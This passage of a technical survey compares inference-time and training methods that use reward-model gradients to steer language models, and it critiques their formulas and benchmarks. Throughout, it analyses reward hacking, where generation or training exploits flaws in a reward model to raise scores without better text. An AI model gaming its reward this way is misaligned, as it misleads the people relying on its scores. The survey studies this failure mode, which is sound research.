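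The same formula applies to bad responses that the reward model overrates. If one response in 100 is nonsense that gets a higher reward than any correct answer, best-of-8 returns nonsense 8% of the time and best-of-64 47%. Raising the reward by exploiting such errors is called reward hacking.

Theorists had concluded that best-of-N is statistically suboptimal, partly for this reason. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure success by win rate, which is how often a response beats another in a direct comparison. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in both samples and computation, under minimal conditions on the two models. Best-of-N is therefore a serious competitor, though N has to be tuned.

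Other methods search in smaller steps. ARGS adds a multiple of the reward to the logit of each likely next token and picks the token with the highest total, much as CAIF does with a classifier. Chunk-level beam search repeatedly extends several partial responses by at most a few dozen tokens each and keeps those with the highest rewards. Rejection sampling draws responses until one passes a test based on its reward. A gradient method has to beat these methods with the same reward model and a similar amount of time.

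### SEA: Langevin steps on a whole response

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) applied COLD's approach to reward models. Its method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), generates a response with the language model and then treats the response's logits as free variables. It uses the straight-through estimator so that the language model and the reward model both receive real tokens. Langevin steps then move the logits towards the RLHF solution π*.

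The signs in the paper's formulas disagree. Yuan and colleagues define E = log π_ref + αr and π* = exp(E)/Z, so a high E means a high probability. They then give the gradient of log π* as −∇E and print the update as y ← y − η∇E + ε. But log π* equals E − log Z, and Z does not depend on the response, so the gradient is +∇E. Langevin dynamics moves towards higher probability, and the correct step is

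**y ← y + η∇[log π_ref(y | x) + α r(x, y)] + ε**

The step as printed would make the response less probable and lower its reward. The rewards in the paper's plots rise during the run, so the program presumably steps in the opposite direction.

In practice, SEA is an optimizer combined with some search. It runs four chains from different starting responses, replaces the plain gradient step with Adam, and stops long before the chains could converge. Since the number of positions is fixed, the result may break off or ramble, so the language model then rewrites it, with instructions to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences. The rewritten text would not follow π* even if the chains had sampled from it.

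The mathematics tests used the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 200 problems each from GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level).

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K reward | MATH accuracy | MATH reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 32.0% | −1.44 | 27.5% | 6.19 |
| Best-of-8 | 42.5% | −1.22 | 19.5% | 4.84 |
| Best-of-64 | 57.0% | 1.78 | 16.0% | 7.41 |
| SEA | 58.0% | 7.28 | 32.0% | 10.83 |

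The paper's 16.36% improvement on MATH is a relative gain over the unsteered model. The absolute gain is 4.5 points, or nine problems out of 200, which could easily be chance. On GSM8K, SEA's average reward was 5.5 points higher than best-of-64's, but it solved only two more problems, so most of the additional reward did not correspond to more correct answers.

The best-of-N results on MATH are suspicious. The best of eight responses had a lower average reward than a single unsteered response, which shouldn't happen if all the responses come from the same distribution. The best-of-N samples may have been drawn at a higher temperature. In tests by Wang and colleagues with a larger model, best-of-8 greatly improved accuracy on similar problems.

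On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, SEA gave truthful answers 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the language model. The best search method for each model scored zero to four percentage points lower. With the 3-billion-parameter model, chunk-level beam search reached a higher average reward than SEA (−2.59 against −2.93) but gave truthful answers only 67% of the time, compared with SEA's 80%.

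An ablation makes it hard to credit the gain in truthfulness to the reward gradient. With a single chain, SEA raised the 1-billion-parameter model's share of truthful answers from 59% to 69%, but the share was higher without the reward term, at 72%. With four chains, removing the reward term lowered the share from 78% to 70%, still well above the unsteered model's 59%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the random exploration of Langevin dynamics. The final rewriting step may also have contributed, but the ablation doesn't test it.

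Lin and Zhang later ran SEA on instruction-tuned Llama models and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the helpfulness of responses to 150 conversational prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores were lower with SEA than without steering, falling from 8.03 to 7.34 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.66 to 6.89 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Yet Yuan and colleagues had reported a higher win rate for SEA (83.3%) than for the unsteered model (66.7%) on prompts from the same collection.

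The two tests used different judges, reward models and versions of Llama, and a disturbance can do more harm to a model that already writes good answers. Lin and Zhang blame incoherent text. A response printed in SEA's paper supports them, as it describes the Higgs boson as "the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model". That wording can pass a truthfulness test, but a judge of overall quality would probably mark it down.

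On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, SEA raised the larger model's accuracy from 44.1% to 49.9% but lowered the smaller model's from 39.5% to 30.7%.

### ∇-Reasoner: optimize the draft, keep one token

∇-Reasoner, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, also optimizes the logits of a whole response. But it uses the optimized logits only to choose the next token, and leaves the rest of the writing to the language model:

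1. The language model writes a complete response and stores its logits z.
2. Twenty gradient steps change the logits at every position to lower the loss.
3. The program draws a new token for the first position from the changed logits.
4. If the token is the same as before, the program keeps it. Otherwise the language model writes a new continuation, and the program accepts the new token only if the complete new response has a higher reward.
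5. The program fixes the chosen token and moves to the next position.

The loss L is the usual one, with the negative reward as the score loss. The tokens enter it through a straight-through formula:

y_i = onehot(z_i) + softmax(z_i/τ) − stop(softmax(z_i/τ))

Here onehot picks the token with the highest logit, and "stop" marks a quantity as a constant. The two softmax terms cancel in the forward pass, so the networks receive a real token. Only the middle term has a derivative in the backward pass. The paper calls this Gumbel-softmax, but the formula contains no Gumbel noise.

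The gradient at each position has three parts. The first compares the token with the language model's prediction from the text before it. The second reflects the token's effect on the probabilities of later tokens, so a later mistake can change an earlier choice of token. The third is the reward gradient.

In the paper's example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The model calculates the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 = $120,000 and gives a loss of $10,000. ∇-Reasoner changes the first "×" to "+". A second revision changes the resulting total from $120,000 to $200,000, and the response ends with the correct profit of $70,000. The language model continues from each revised token, so the rest of the solution can change to fit. SEA would have to change all the affected tokens together.

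Optimizing at every position would take hours per problem, so ∇-Reasoner skips positions where the model is confident or the gradient is small, which avoids 89% of the optimization runs. Skipping confident positions loses little because the softmax is saturated there. ∇-Reasoner also reuses the gradient at the one-hot tokens until a token in the response changes, and it generates at most eight continuations per problem.

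### Accuracy and rejected candidates

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AIME 2025 is a harder competition, and Qwen 2.5 here is the version specialized in mathematics.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 43.8 | 6.7 | 71.2 | 40.6 |
| Most common answer of 8 | 69.8 | 20.0 | 76.6 | 54.8 |
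| Best-of-8 | 70.2 | 13.3 | 77.8 | 52.2 |
| RAP, a tree search | 68.6 | 14.2 | 80.2 | 55.4 |
| ∇-Reasoner | 71.0 | 15.0 | 80.4 | 55.8 |

The improvement of "over 20%" in the paper's abstract is relative to a single response. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500, ∇-Reasoner leads best-of-8 by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500 in a single run. Its lead is larger for the other two models, at 2.6 and 3.6 points, but the tree search comes within half a point of ∇-Reasoner on both. On AIME 2025, taking the most common of eight answers worked better than ∇-Reasoner, without using a reward model. Increasing the reward model from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the Instruct model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 80.4% to 80.8%.

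Wang and colleagues also measured how often a candidate failed to raise the reward. With independent samples, the k-th has a 1/k chance of being the best so far. For best-of-8 the expected share of rejected candidates is therefore

1 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8)/8 = 66%

The measured rejection rates for best-of-8 were 65.9% to 66.9%. For ∇-Reasoner they were 32.8% with Qwen-2.5-7B, 28.9% with its Instruct version and 40.1% with Llama, so ∇-Reasoner's candidates raised the reward much more often.

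This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence that the gradient helps, but the two methods differ in more than their use of the gradient. Best-of-8 generates each response from the beginning, whereas ∇-Reasoner keeps the text so far and changes a token where the model is uncertain. A better control would sample new tokens at the same positions without the gradient steps.

The published settings make that control more important. The optimizer is a version of Adam, which moves each logit by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. The learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001 over the 20 steps, so a logit can move by only about 0.11 in total. In the film review, "dull" has a logit of 2.0 and "wonderful" 0.5. At the sampling temperature of 0.5, the odds in favour of "dull" start at 20 to 1, and the optimization can lower them only to about 13 to 1. If the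 program applies these settings directly to the logits, many of its token changes must come largely from the random draw.

### Model calls, computation and time

Wang and colleagues report that ∇-Reasoner needs up to 40.2% fewer "model calls" than search. They count either generating one token or processing a whole response in parallel as one call, on the grounds that both take about the same time on a well-equipped computer. But processing 1,000 tokens in parallel takes far more arithmetic than generating one, and the backward pass adds more.

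The appendix gives measurements for 83 competition problems, based on recorded runs that the researchers replayed on eight H200 GPUs under idealized conditions.

| Method | Writing | Optimization | Total time | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 136.1 s | none | 136.1 s | 9.5 × 10^15 |
| ∇-Reasoner | 106.2 s | 45.9 s | 152.1 s | 2.5 × 10^17 |

∇-Reasoner took 12% longer than best-of-8 and performed about 26 times as many operations, so its fewer model calls did not mean less computation. Best-of-N could have generated roughly nine responses per problem in the same time, or about 200 with the same number of operations. The accuracy comparison with best-of-8 is therefore fair if time is what matters. More samples wouldn't necessarily have improved best-of-N's accuracy, given the risk of reward hacking.

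### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that if responses from the original model follow the gradient of L, with random noise added continuously, their distribution after infinite time is the one that ideal RLHF training would produce. In principle, optimizing individual responses can therefore replace training the model.

The theorem assumes that the language model and the reward model extend from tokens to all points in a continuous space. Both models can process soft tokens, which lie between real ones, but real text doesn't determine the gradients there, and different gradients lead to different motion. The theorem describes only the distribution over continuous points, so it doesn't guarantee the right proportions after rounding to tokens, a problem Du and colleagues identified in COLD.

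∇-Reasoner also departs from the theorem because it takes 20 steps without noise and follows a biased straight-through gradient. The theorem motivates the loss, but evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### GGRO: a gradient-chosen token at uncertain positions

Lin and Zhang's method, Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), intervenes even less. It uses the reward gradient to choose a "nudging token" at a few positions and has the language model write everything in between:

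1. The language model writes, always picking the most probable token, until the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. The stretch written so far is a segment.
2. The reward model rates the segment, and one backward pass gives a gradient value for every possible token at its first position.
3. The token with the best value becomes the start of the segment, and the language model writes the rest again.
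4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are up to eight candidates. The program keeps the one with the highest reward and continues from there.

The entropy threshold is 1.5 for conversation and 2.0 for reasoning. An even choice among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39, and an even choice among five has an entropy of 1.61. The distribution over "dull", "fine" and "wonderful" has an entropy of 0.91, so it would not trigger an intervention.

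The choice of token uses the same linear substitution estimate as Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing, with a reward model in place of the sentiment classifier. Let G_j be the reward's gradient for token j, and let ŷ_j be 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. The printed formula, the paper's equation 4, picks the token with the highest

exp(−G_j (1 − ŷ_j))

The minus sign favours tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the reward. If the current token is "dull" and the gradient is +2 for "wonderful" and −1 for "fine", the formula picks "fine". The paper's appendix derives the rule for a target distribution exp(U), where U is a quantity to raise. With the reward as U, the sign is positive, and GGRO should choose

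**n = argmax_j G_j (1 − ŷ_j)**

The error apparently comes from mixing two conventions. Lin and Zhang insert −R, an energy that should be lowered, into a rule for raising a quantity. They describe the aim as finding tokens that increase the reward, which also requires the plus sign.

Even the corrected formula is a simplification, because the predicted change from a substitution is G_j minus the current token's gradient, and the formula omits that subtraction. If the current token has a gradient of 5 and another has 3, switching should lower the reward by 2, yet the formula gives the other token 3 and the current one 0. Choosing among finished segments can discard such mistakes, provided the reward model rates the unfinished response reliably.

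### GGRO against search

Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. ARC-Challenge consists of school-level science questions.

| Method | Helpfulness (1–10) | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| SEA | 7.34 | 87.8% | 49.9% |
| ARGS | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% |
| Rejection sampling | 8.57 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
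| GGRO | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

GGRO is ahead in every column, but search without gradients achieves most of the improvement over the unsteered model. In direct comparisons of helpfulness, Gemini chose GGRO's response about as often as best-of-64's (45.3% and 44.7% of cases). With the 3-billion-parameter model, GGRO and best-of-64 scored the same on helpfulness and ARC-Challenge, and GGRO led by 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro.

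The ablations show how much of this comes from the gradient.

| Version of GGRO | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 54.0% |
| Segments sampled without a gradient | 93.0% | 52.9% |
| Nudging token drawn at random from the gradient's distribution | 89.0% | 53.3% |
| Trigger based on the top token's probability instead of entropy | 91.0% | 52.4% |

The gradient adds 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro. The test sets have 100 and 210 questions, so each difference is only two or three questions. Drawing the nudging token at random gave worse results on ARC-Challenge than using no gradient at all. Lin and Zhang explain that large reward models give noisy token-level gradients and that random draws often introduce incoherent tokens. Changing the trigger lowered scores more than removing the gradient did on both tests, so where to intervene mattered at least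 as much as which token to use.

On safety benchmarks, Yuan et al. and Lin and Zhang each found that their own method produced fewer harmful responses than best-of-64. Removing GGRO's gradient reduced performance more on these benchmarks than on reasoning.

GGRO's clearest advantage over best-of-64 is speed on long answers. For 100 MMLU-Pro questions, GGRO took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293. On short conversational responses, GGRO was slower, taking 252 minutes to best-of-64's 201. But best-of-64 uses a lot of compute for a best-of-N method, and a smaller N might have been both faster and more accurate.

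### Learning from reward values alone

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MISVO, which also improves samples during the search but does not differentiate the reward model. MISVO adds a vector to the language model's last hidden state at each position, which shifts the logits much as BOLT's biases do. It generates a batch of responses, updates the vectors by policy gradient, and repeats this for 16 or 32 rounds. It then returns the response with the highest reward.

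A penalty keeps the output close to the original model's. It equals half the variance of the logit changes under the original probabilities and approximates the KL divergence when the changes are small. For example, adding 1 to the logit of "wonderful" gives a penalty of 0.06, while the true KL divergence is 0.09.

MISVO needs only reward values, so it works with checkers that have no gradient. In a programming test, the reward was the share of unit tests a program passed. With the same number of samples as best-of-N, MISVO raised the pass rate from 70.3% to 73.9% for a 1.2-billion-parameter model and from 73.9% to 76.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, both methods reached 73.3%.

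On conversational prompts, MISVO achieved higher rewards than best-of-N with all four language models, for example 10.25 against 9.81 with the largest. But Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward model guided the search and provided the final scores. Nobody has yet compared MISVO directly with SEA, ∇-Reasoner or GGRO, so it is unclear how much a reward model's gradient adds to a search that already learns from its samples.

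### Reward hacking during decoding

Lin and Zhang tested best-of-N and GGRO on MMLU-Pro with increasing amounts of time. As N increased from 2 to 48, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward of its chosen responses kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily as the number of candidates per segment increased from one to eight, and its reward levelled off.

They attribute GGRO's resistance to reward hacking to its narrower search, which tries only a few candidates and follows the gradient, so it is less likely to select text that the reward model badly overrates. But the experiment has no curve for choosing among segments without a gradient, so it can't show whether the gradient reduces reward hacking or merely does no harm at this scale.

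A test of MISVO's penalty gives more direct evidence that limiting the change to the model can help. On 100 prompts with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the steered distributions had a KL divergence from the original ones of 47.5 with the penalty and 162.2 without it. The best reward was also slightly higher with the penalty (9.60 against 9.31), but this score again comes from the reward model, not from an independent measure of quality.

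Yuan and colleagues used independent judges to evaluate SEA. GPT-4o gave it a win rate of 90.5%, compared with 74.6% for best-of-128. They also report that both methods stay about equally close to the original model, with KL divergences of 3.91 and 3.86, and conclude that SEA's reward hacking is no more severe than best-of-128's.

The two divergences are probably not comparable. The value for best-of-128 matches a standard formula for whole responses, log N − (N − 1)/N. For SEA, the paper also plots the divergence at each token position, and in one response it is about 5 at most positions and close to 8 at some later ones. Summed over several dozen tokens, these values far exceed 3.91, which is presumably a per-token average. SEA may therefore have moved much further from the original model than best-of-128 did, into text where the reward model's ratings are less reliable.

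## 2023–2026: Training the language model through the score

SEA, ∇-Reasoner and GGRO all need a reward model for every response they write. Training moves that cost to the start, by changing the language model's weights until its ordinary output scores well. The loss is the same as before, but the gradient has to travel one stage further, from the logits into the weights:

∂L/∂θ = Σ_t (∂z_t/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L/∂z_t

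Here θ stands for the weights and z_t for the logits at position t. Errors in the gradient also last longer in training than in steering. Steering that exploits a flaw in the reward model spoils one response, but training that exploits the flaw can affect every response the model writes afterward.

### Learning from score values alone

Most reward training uses the policy gradient instead, with a baseline to reduce its variance. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that reduces variance most is the expected reward for the prompt. PPO, long the standard method, trains an extra network to predict this value. GRPO, an alternative that needs less compute, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

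GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response. If "The film was slow but wonderful" earns an above-average reward, GRPO raises the probability of both "slow" and "wonderful". A reward gradient could give the two words different updates, but it requires access to the reward model's internals and reintroduces the bias of continuous relaxations.

### A dialogue assistant and a test with 30 choices

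Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, trained assistants for tasks such as booking hotels and trains. They first learned a reward function from ranked sets of dialogues. In the basic version, the assistant learns to imitate recorded responses, with more weight on those with higher rewards. The full version adds the reward's gradient, passed through Gumbel-softmax at temperature 1.

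The main measure combines task completion and overlap with reference responses. The gradient raised it from 106.27 to 106.83 with one reward-learning method and from 106.40 to 106.54 with another. The best earlier system scored 104.78, so most of the improvement came from the learned reward rather than from differentiating it. Changing one function in the reward's training loss, without any gradient through tokens, brought the second method to 106.77.

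The study's variance measurements come from a much smaller problem, in which a program has to learn which of 30 options is best, drawing one sample per update. Option x has a reward of 0.5 + x/900, so the rewards run from 0.501 to 0.533. The variance of the policy gradient began at about 10⁻² and fell to about 10⁻⁴, while that of Gumbel-softmax stayed near 10⁻⁶. The policy gradient got stuck on a poor option, and Gumbel-softmax found the best one.

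This comparison overstates the advantage of Gumbel-softmax, because nearly all of the policy gradient's noise comes from the constant 0.5. With equal starting probabilities and no baseline, the policy gradient formula gives a variance of 0.0086, which matches the measurement. Subtracting the average reward would cut that to 0.000003, about 3,000 times less and close to the Gumbel-softmax figure. The constant does not affect a relaxed gradient, which depends only on differences in reward. Feng and colleagues did not report the variance in the dialogue model itself, which has a vocabulary of more than 30,000 tokens.

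### DRAKES: backpropagating through a diffusion model

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to masked diffusion models for DNA and proteins. Its method, DRAKES, replaces each random choice during generation with a Gumbel-softmax mixture, which becomes the model's input at the next step. The gradient of the final reward can then flow back through the steps into the weights. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, and in the ideal case training produces the RLHF distribution.

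At the last step, DRAKES switches to the straight-through version, so the reward model receives a one-hot sequence. Wang and colleagues found that this improved the results, because one-hot inputs resemble the reward model's training data. They give no figure for the gain. The earlier steps still pass on mixtures, which only the diffusion model processes.

Generating a DNA sequence takes 128 steps, but the gradient normally passes through only the last 50. The table gives results for other limits and for training without the KL penalty. The last column compares three-letter patterns in the generated DNA with those in the most active natural sequences.

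| Steps the gradient passes through | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Similarity to natural DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.17 | 95.9% | 0.57 |
| 50 | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| 75 | 4.61 | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| 50, no KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |

A longer path uses more memory, and lengthening it from 50 to 75 steps made every measure worse. So a more complete gradient isn't necessarily more useful. GILC, which needs no training, later got better results on the same tasks while leaving out the denoiser's Jacobian.

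The last row shows reward hacking that a second reward model did not detect. The activity figures come from this second network, which was trained on different chromosomes than the network that supplied the gradient, yet it also gave higher scores to the sequences made without the penalty. Wang and colleagues explain that this happened because the chromosomes contain many similar regions. Only the accessibility test, which uses another kind of data, and the comparison with natural DNA revealed the problem.

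For proteins the penalty mattered even more. Without it, all the generated proteins were predicted to be stable but only 34.1% folded into the required shape, so the overall success rate was no better than the untrained model's 34.4%. With it, 86.4% were stable, 91.8% folded correctly and 78.6% did both.

The main comparison does not include policy-gradient training, which has since become common for diffusion language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a family of GRPO variants. The policy gradient needs the probability of a finished response, which a masked diffusion model doesn't directly provide, so these variants have to estimate it. According to the survey, errors in one such estimate may cause high variance.

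### GRADE: soft tokens inside the generation loop

Nel (2026) proposes in *GRADE* to replace the policy gradient with backpropagation for ordinary language models. In a task close to the running example, the model is given the opening of a film review and has to continue it positively.

1. The language model reads the opening and computes logits for the next token.
2. The program keeps the 256 highest logits, adds Gumbel noise and applies softmax.
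3. It averages the token embeddings with these weights and feeds the result back into the language model as the next input.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat for up to 64 tokens, and the reward model then rates the whole sequence.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the reward model and back through every generation step into the weights.

GRADE-STE is the straight-through version of this loop. In both versions, the gradient for an early token includes that token's influence on later tokens, as in BOLT.

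The method needs more memory than sampling because the program must keep or recompute the intermediate results of all 64 steps. Most of the memory presumably goes to the intermediate results of the two networks, though Nel reports no memory measurements. Nel puts the vocabulary at about 32,000 tokens, so keeping only 256 of them reduces the stored mixtures from about two million numbers to 16,000, which saves only a few megabytes. The reward gradient then cannot raise any token outside those 256. The program processes one text at a time and fits on a GPU with 80 gigabytes.

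The language model is Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters. Training changes only small matrices added to its attention layers, a technique called LoRA. The reward model is the same network with frozen weights, topped by a small classifier trained on 5,000 reviews. Every method ran for 250 updates of 16 texts each.

| Method | Test reward | Reported gradient variation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
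| GRADE, soft tokens | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | 1.5 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |

The main result is that GRADE-STE scored 0.763, 50% higher than PPO's 0.510, but PPO is a weak baseline here. Nel lists one PPO configuration and describes no search for better settings. PPO also had only 250 updates to train its extra network, and it scored below REINFORCE, the simple method it is meant to improve on. REINFORCE, at 0.617, is the fairer comparison, though it could have run for twice as many updates in the time GRADE-STE took.

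The paper doesn't give the untrained model's score, so it is unclear how much any of the methods improved it. The KL divergence between the REINFORCE-trained model and the original stayed near zero, which suggests that REINFORCE barely changed the model. A higher learning rate might have helped, but all four methods used the same rate.

Both methods share a training objective that subtracts 0.1 times the KL divergence from the reward. GRADE-STE's plotted divergence was 10 to 12. If this is the divergence used in the objective, the penalty was 1.0 to 1.2 and GRADE-STE ended with a total between −0.2 and −0.4, so REINFORCE did better, with a total near 0.6.

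The test reviews are new, but the test reward appears to come from the same reward model that supplied the training gradient. The paper doesn't check the texts with a second classifier, human ratings or a measure of fluency. Because the KL divergence is so large, some of GRADE-STE's high reward could come from reward hacking.

The claim that GRADE-STE's gradient variance is "over 14× lower" than REINFORCE's is also hard to interpret. The text describes the figures as standard deviations, so a ratio of 14 would mean a variance about 200 times lower. Nel doesn't explain whether the figures measure variation between repeated estimates at the same weights or variation over the course of training. Nel also doesn't report the average size of the gradients, which matters because dividing a reward by ten would make its gradient's standard deviation ten times smaller without making the direction any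 more reliable.

Relaxation alone did not reduce the variation. The paper sketches a proof that a Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than the policy gradient, but the figure for plain GRADE is more than 1,000 times REINFORCE's. One likely reason is that the temperature stayed high. Nel planned to lower it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but training stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.8. At a temperature of 2, the earlier mixture for "The film was" becomes 48% "dull", 29% "fine" and 23% "wonderful" even before the noise is added. After a few such steps, both networks are processing text unlike their training data. GRADE-STE avoids this by using real tokens in the forward pass, as Havrylov and Titov did in 2017.

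By contrast, *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) describes soft outputs as the less noisy choice. Its generator produces all positions in one step, so the soft outputs don't feed into a long chain of later predictions.

### What the output layer lets through

Even a perfect gradient for the logits has to pass the language model's output layer before it reaches most of the weights. This layer computes the logits as z = Wh, where h is the last hidden state. Backpropagation multiplies by the same matrix in the other direction:

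∂L/∂h = Wᵀ ∂L/∂z

The version of GPT-2 used in BOLT has 1,280 numbers in h and 50,257 logits. The gradient for the logits can point in about 50,000 independent directions, and this multiplication removes all but 1,280 of them.

Suppose, for instance, that h is a single number and the output weights are 1 for "good", 0 for "fine" and −1 for "bad". The soft-token gradient in the earlier example was −0.215, −0.214 and +0.429, so gradient descent on the logits themselves would raise "good" and "fine" about equally. But changing h moves the logits for "good" and "bad" by equal amounts in opposite directions and leaves "fine" unchanged. The part of the gradient that a change in h can produce is therefore −0.322, 0 and +0.322.

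Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much of the gradient is lost in five families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The lost part has 95% to 99% of the length of the full gradient. Because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the surviving part about 14% to 31% of the full length, not 1% to 5%. This agrees with the cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 that they found between the surviving part and the full gradient.

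They also tested whether this slows learning. They trained eight 2-billion-parameter models with identical inner layers and limited the output layer to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The 4,096-dimension model reached the 32-dimension model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training text. In another test, the model only had to repeat one symbol. With a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols and 576 hidden dimensions, it failed to learn this at every learning rate they tried, although a solution exists.

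The gradient for h is exact even though part of the logit gradient vanishes, because no change to h could produce those logit changes while W stays fixed. But a good direction for the logits may therefore be one that changes to h can barely produce. This restriction applies to GRADE, whose LoRA matrices leave the output layer unchanged, and to BOLT and MISVO, which work through the output layer. COLD and SEA avoid it by adjusting the logits directly.

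These measurements were made with the next-token prediction loss, so a reward gradient could lose a larger or smaller share. The policy gradient passes through the same layer, so the bottleneck gives it no advantage.

### Using the gradient only to assign credit

Two methods from 2026 use GRPO to set the direction of the update and the gradient to set how strongly each token counts. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge, which reads a response and a criterion and answers "True" or "False". One backward pass gives the gradient g_t of the log-probability of that answer with respect to each token's embedding e_t. The method then computes g_t·e_t for every token and applies a softmax across the response to get each token's share of the reward.

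Suppose "truly wonderful film" earns a reward of 1 and the products for its three tokens are 0.2, 1.5 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the tokens' shares of the reward are 0.18, 0.67 and 0.15. GRPO then credits each token with its own share plus those of all later tokens, so "truly" gets 1.00, "wonderful" gets 0.82 and "film" gets 0.15.

The product g_t·e_t is a linear estimate of the effect of replacing the token's embedding with zeros. That is a large change, and linear estimates of large changes have been poor elsewhere. But an error here can only assign credit to the wrong token, and can't give a bad response a high total, because the total comes from the judge's actual answers.

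The judge is a frozen copy of the untrained model, and a larger external model grades the final results. The table shows scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on two medical and two scientific question sets. RuscaRL is another method that rewards whole responses.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
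| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| Shares from gradient size only | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Grad2Reward beat plain GRPO on all four sets, and scores from a second external grader showed the same result. On the two medical sets, GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps to reach the same level. Using the gradient's size but not its direction helped on two sets and hurt on the other two. The paper presents this variant as a consistent improvement, but its ablation table lists the untrained model's scores in the row labelled GRPO.

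*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* carries the reward gradient one stage further, to the language model's logits, with the straight-through estimator. Its method, DATC, compares this gradient with the direction that makes the sampled token more probable:

d_t = (reward gradient for the logits) · (gradient of the sampled token's log-probability)

In the three-token example, with log σ(e) as the reward, d_t is −0.25 when the sampled token is "bad". If the response as a whole did well, GRPO would still make "bad" more probable, but DATC would give that token less weight. If the response did badly, "bad" would get more weight and lose probability faster. The weights stay between 0.25 and 4 and average 1, so the response's total weight is unchanged.

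The experiments used policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. With the base version of Qwen3-14B, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test that compares responses with reference answers, rose from 37.4% with GRPO to 49.6% with DATC. With the version already trained to follow instructions, it rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the variation between DATC runs. DATC added 5.7% to 9.1% to the total GPU time and requires the two models to share a tokenizer.

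Ablations on the base model show that the gradient's direction matters. When the weights depended only on the sizes of the two gradients and ignored the angle between them, the win rate fell to 1.5%, below the 7.0% measured before reinforcement learning. Shuffling DATC's weights among the tokens gave 32.6%, slightly worse than plain GRPO. P2T, which uses the reward model's gradient to estimate the effect of replacing tokens but ignores the policy's own probabilities, reached 36.4%, also no better than plain GRPO.

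## 2019–2026: Testing when the classifier's gradient is informative

Steering and training with a score's gradient both assume that the gradient points towards better text, but few experiments check this directly. A gradient is informative if it passes two checks. First, if it ranks one token change above another, making each change separately should move the score in that order. Second, when the score rises, independent judges should agree that the text has improved. This definition is stricter than that of Paulus and colleagues, who ask for a stable direction that improves the objective, because the objective can improve while the text gets worse.

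### A test for a new scorer

Anyone with access to the language model and the scorer can run the following test.

1. Have the language model write 100 texts of the kind to be steered, and pick five positions in each.
2. Run one backward pass through the scorer per text. This gives a gradient value G_j for every token j at every position. The forecast for replacing the current token c with j is G_j − G_c.
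3. At each position, take the language model's 250 most probable tokens. Substitute the ten with the best forecasts and ten random ones, one at a time, and run the scorer on each new text.
4. Compare the forecasts with the actual changes in score, and check whether the ten best beat the ten random ones.
5. Run the complete steering method. Have people and a classifier trained on other data rate its texts, along with unsteered texts and best-of-N texts chosen by the same scorer in the same time.

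Step 3 takes 10,000 runs of the scorer, as many as reweighting 100 candidates per token needs for a single 100-token review.

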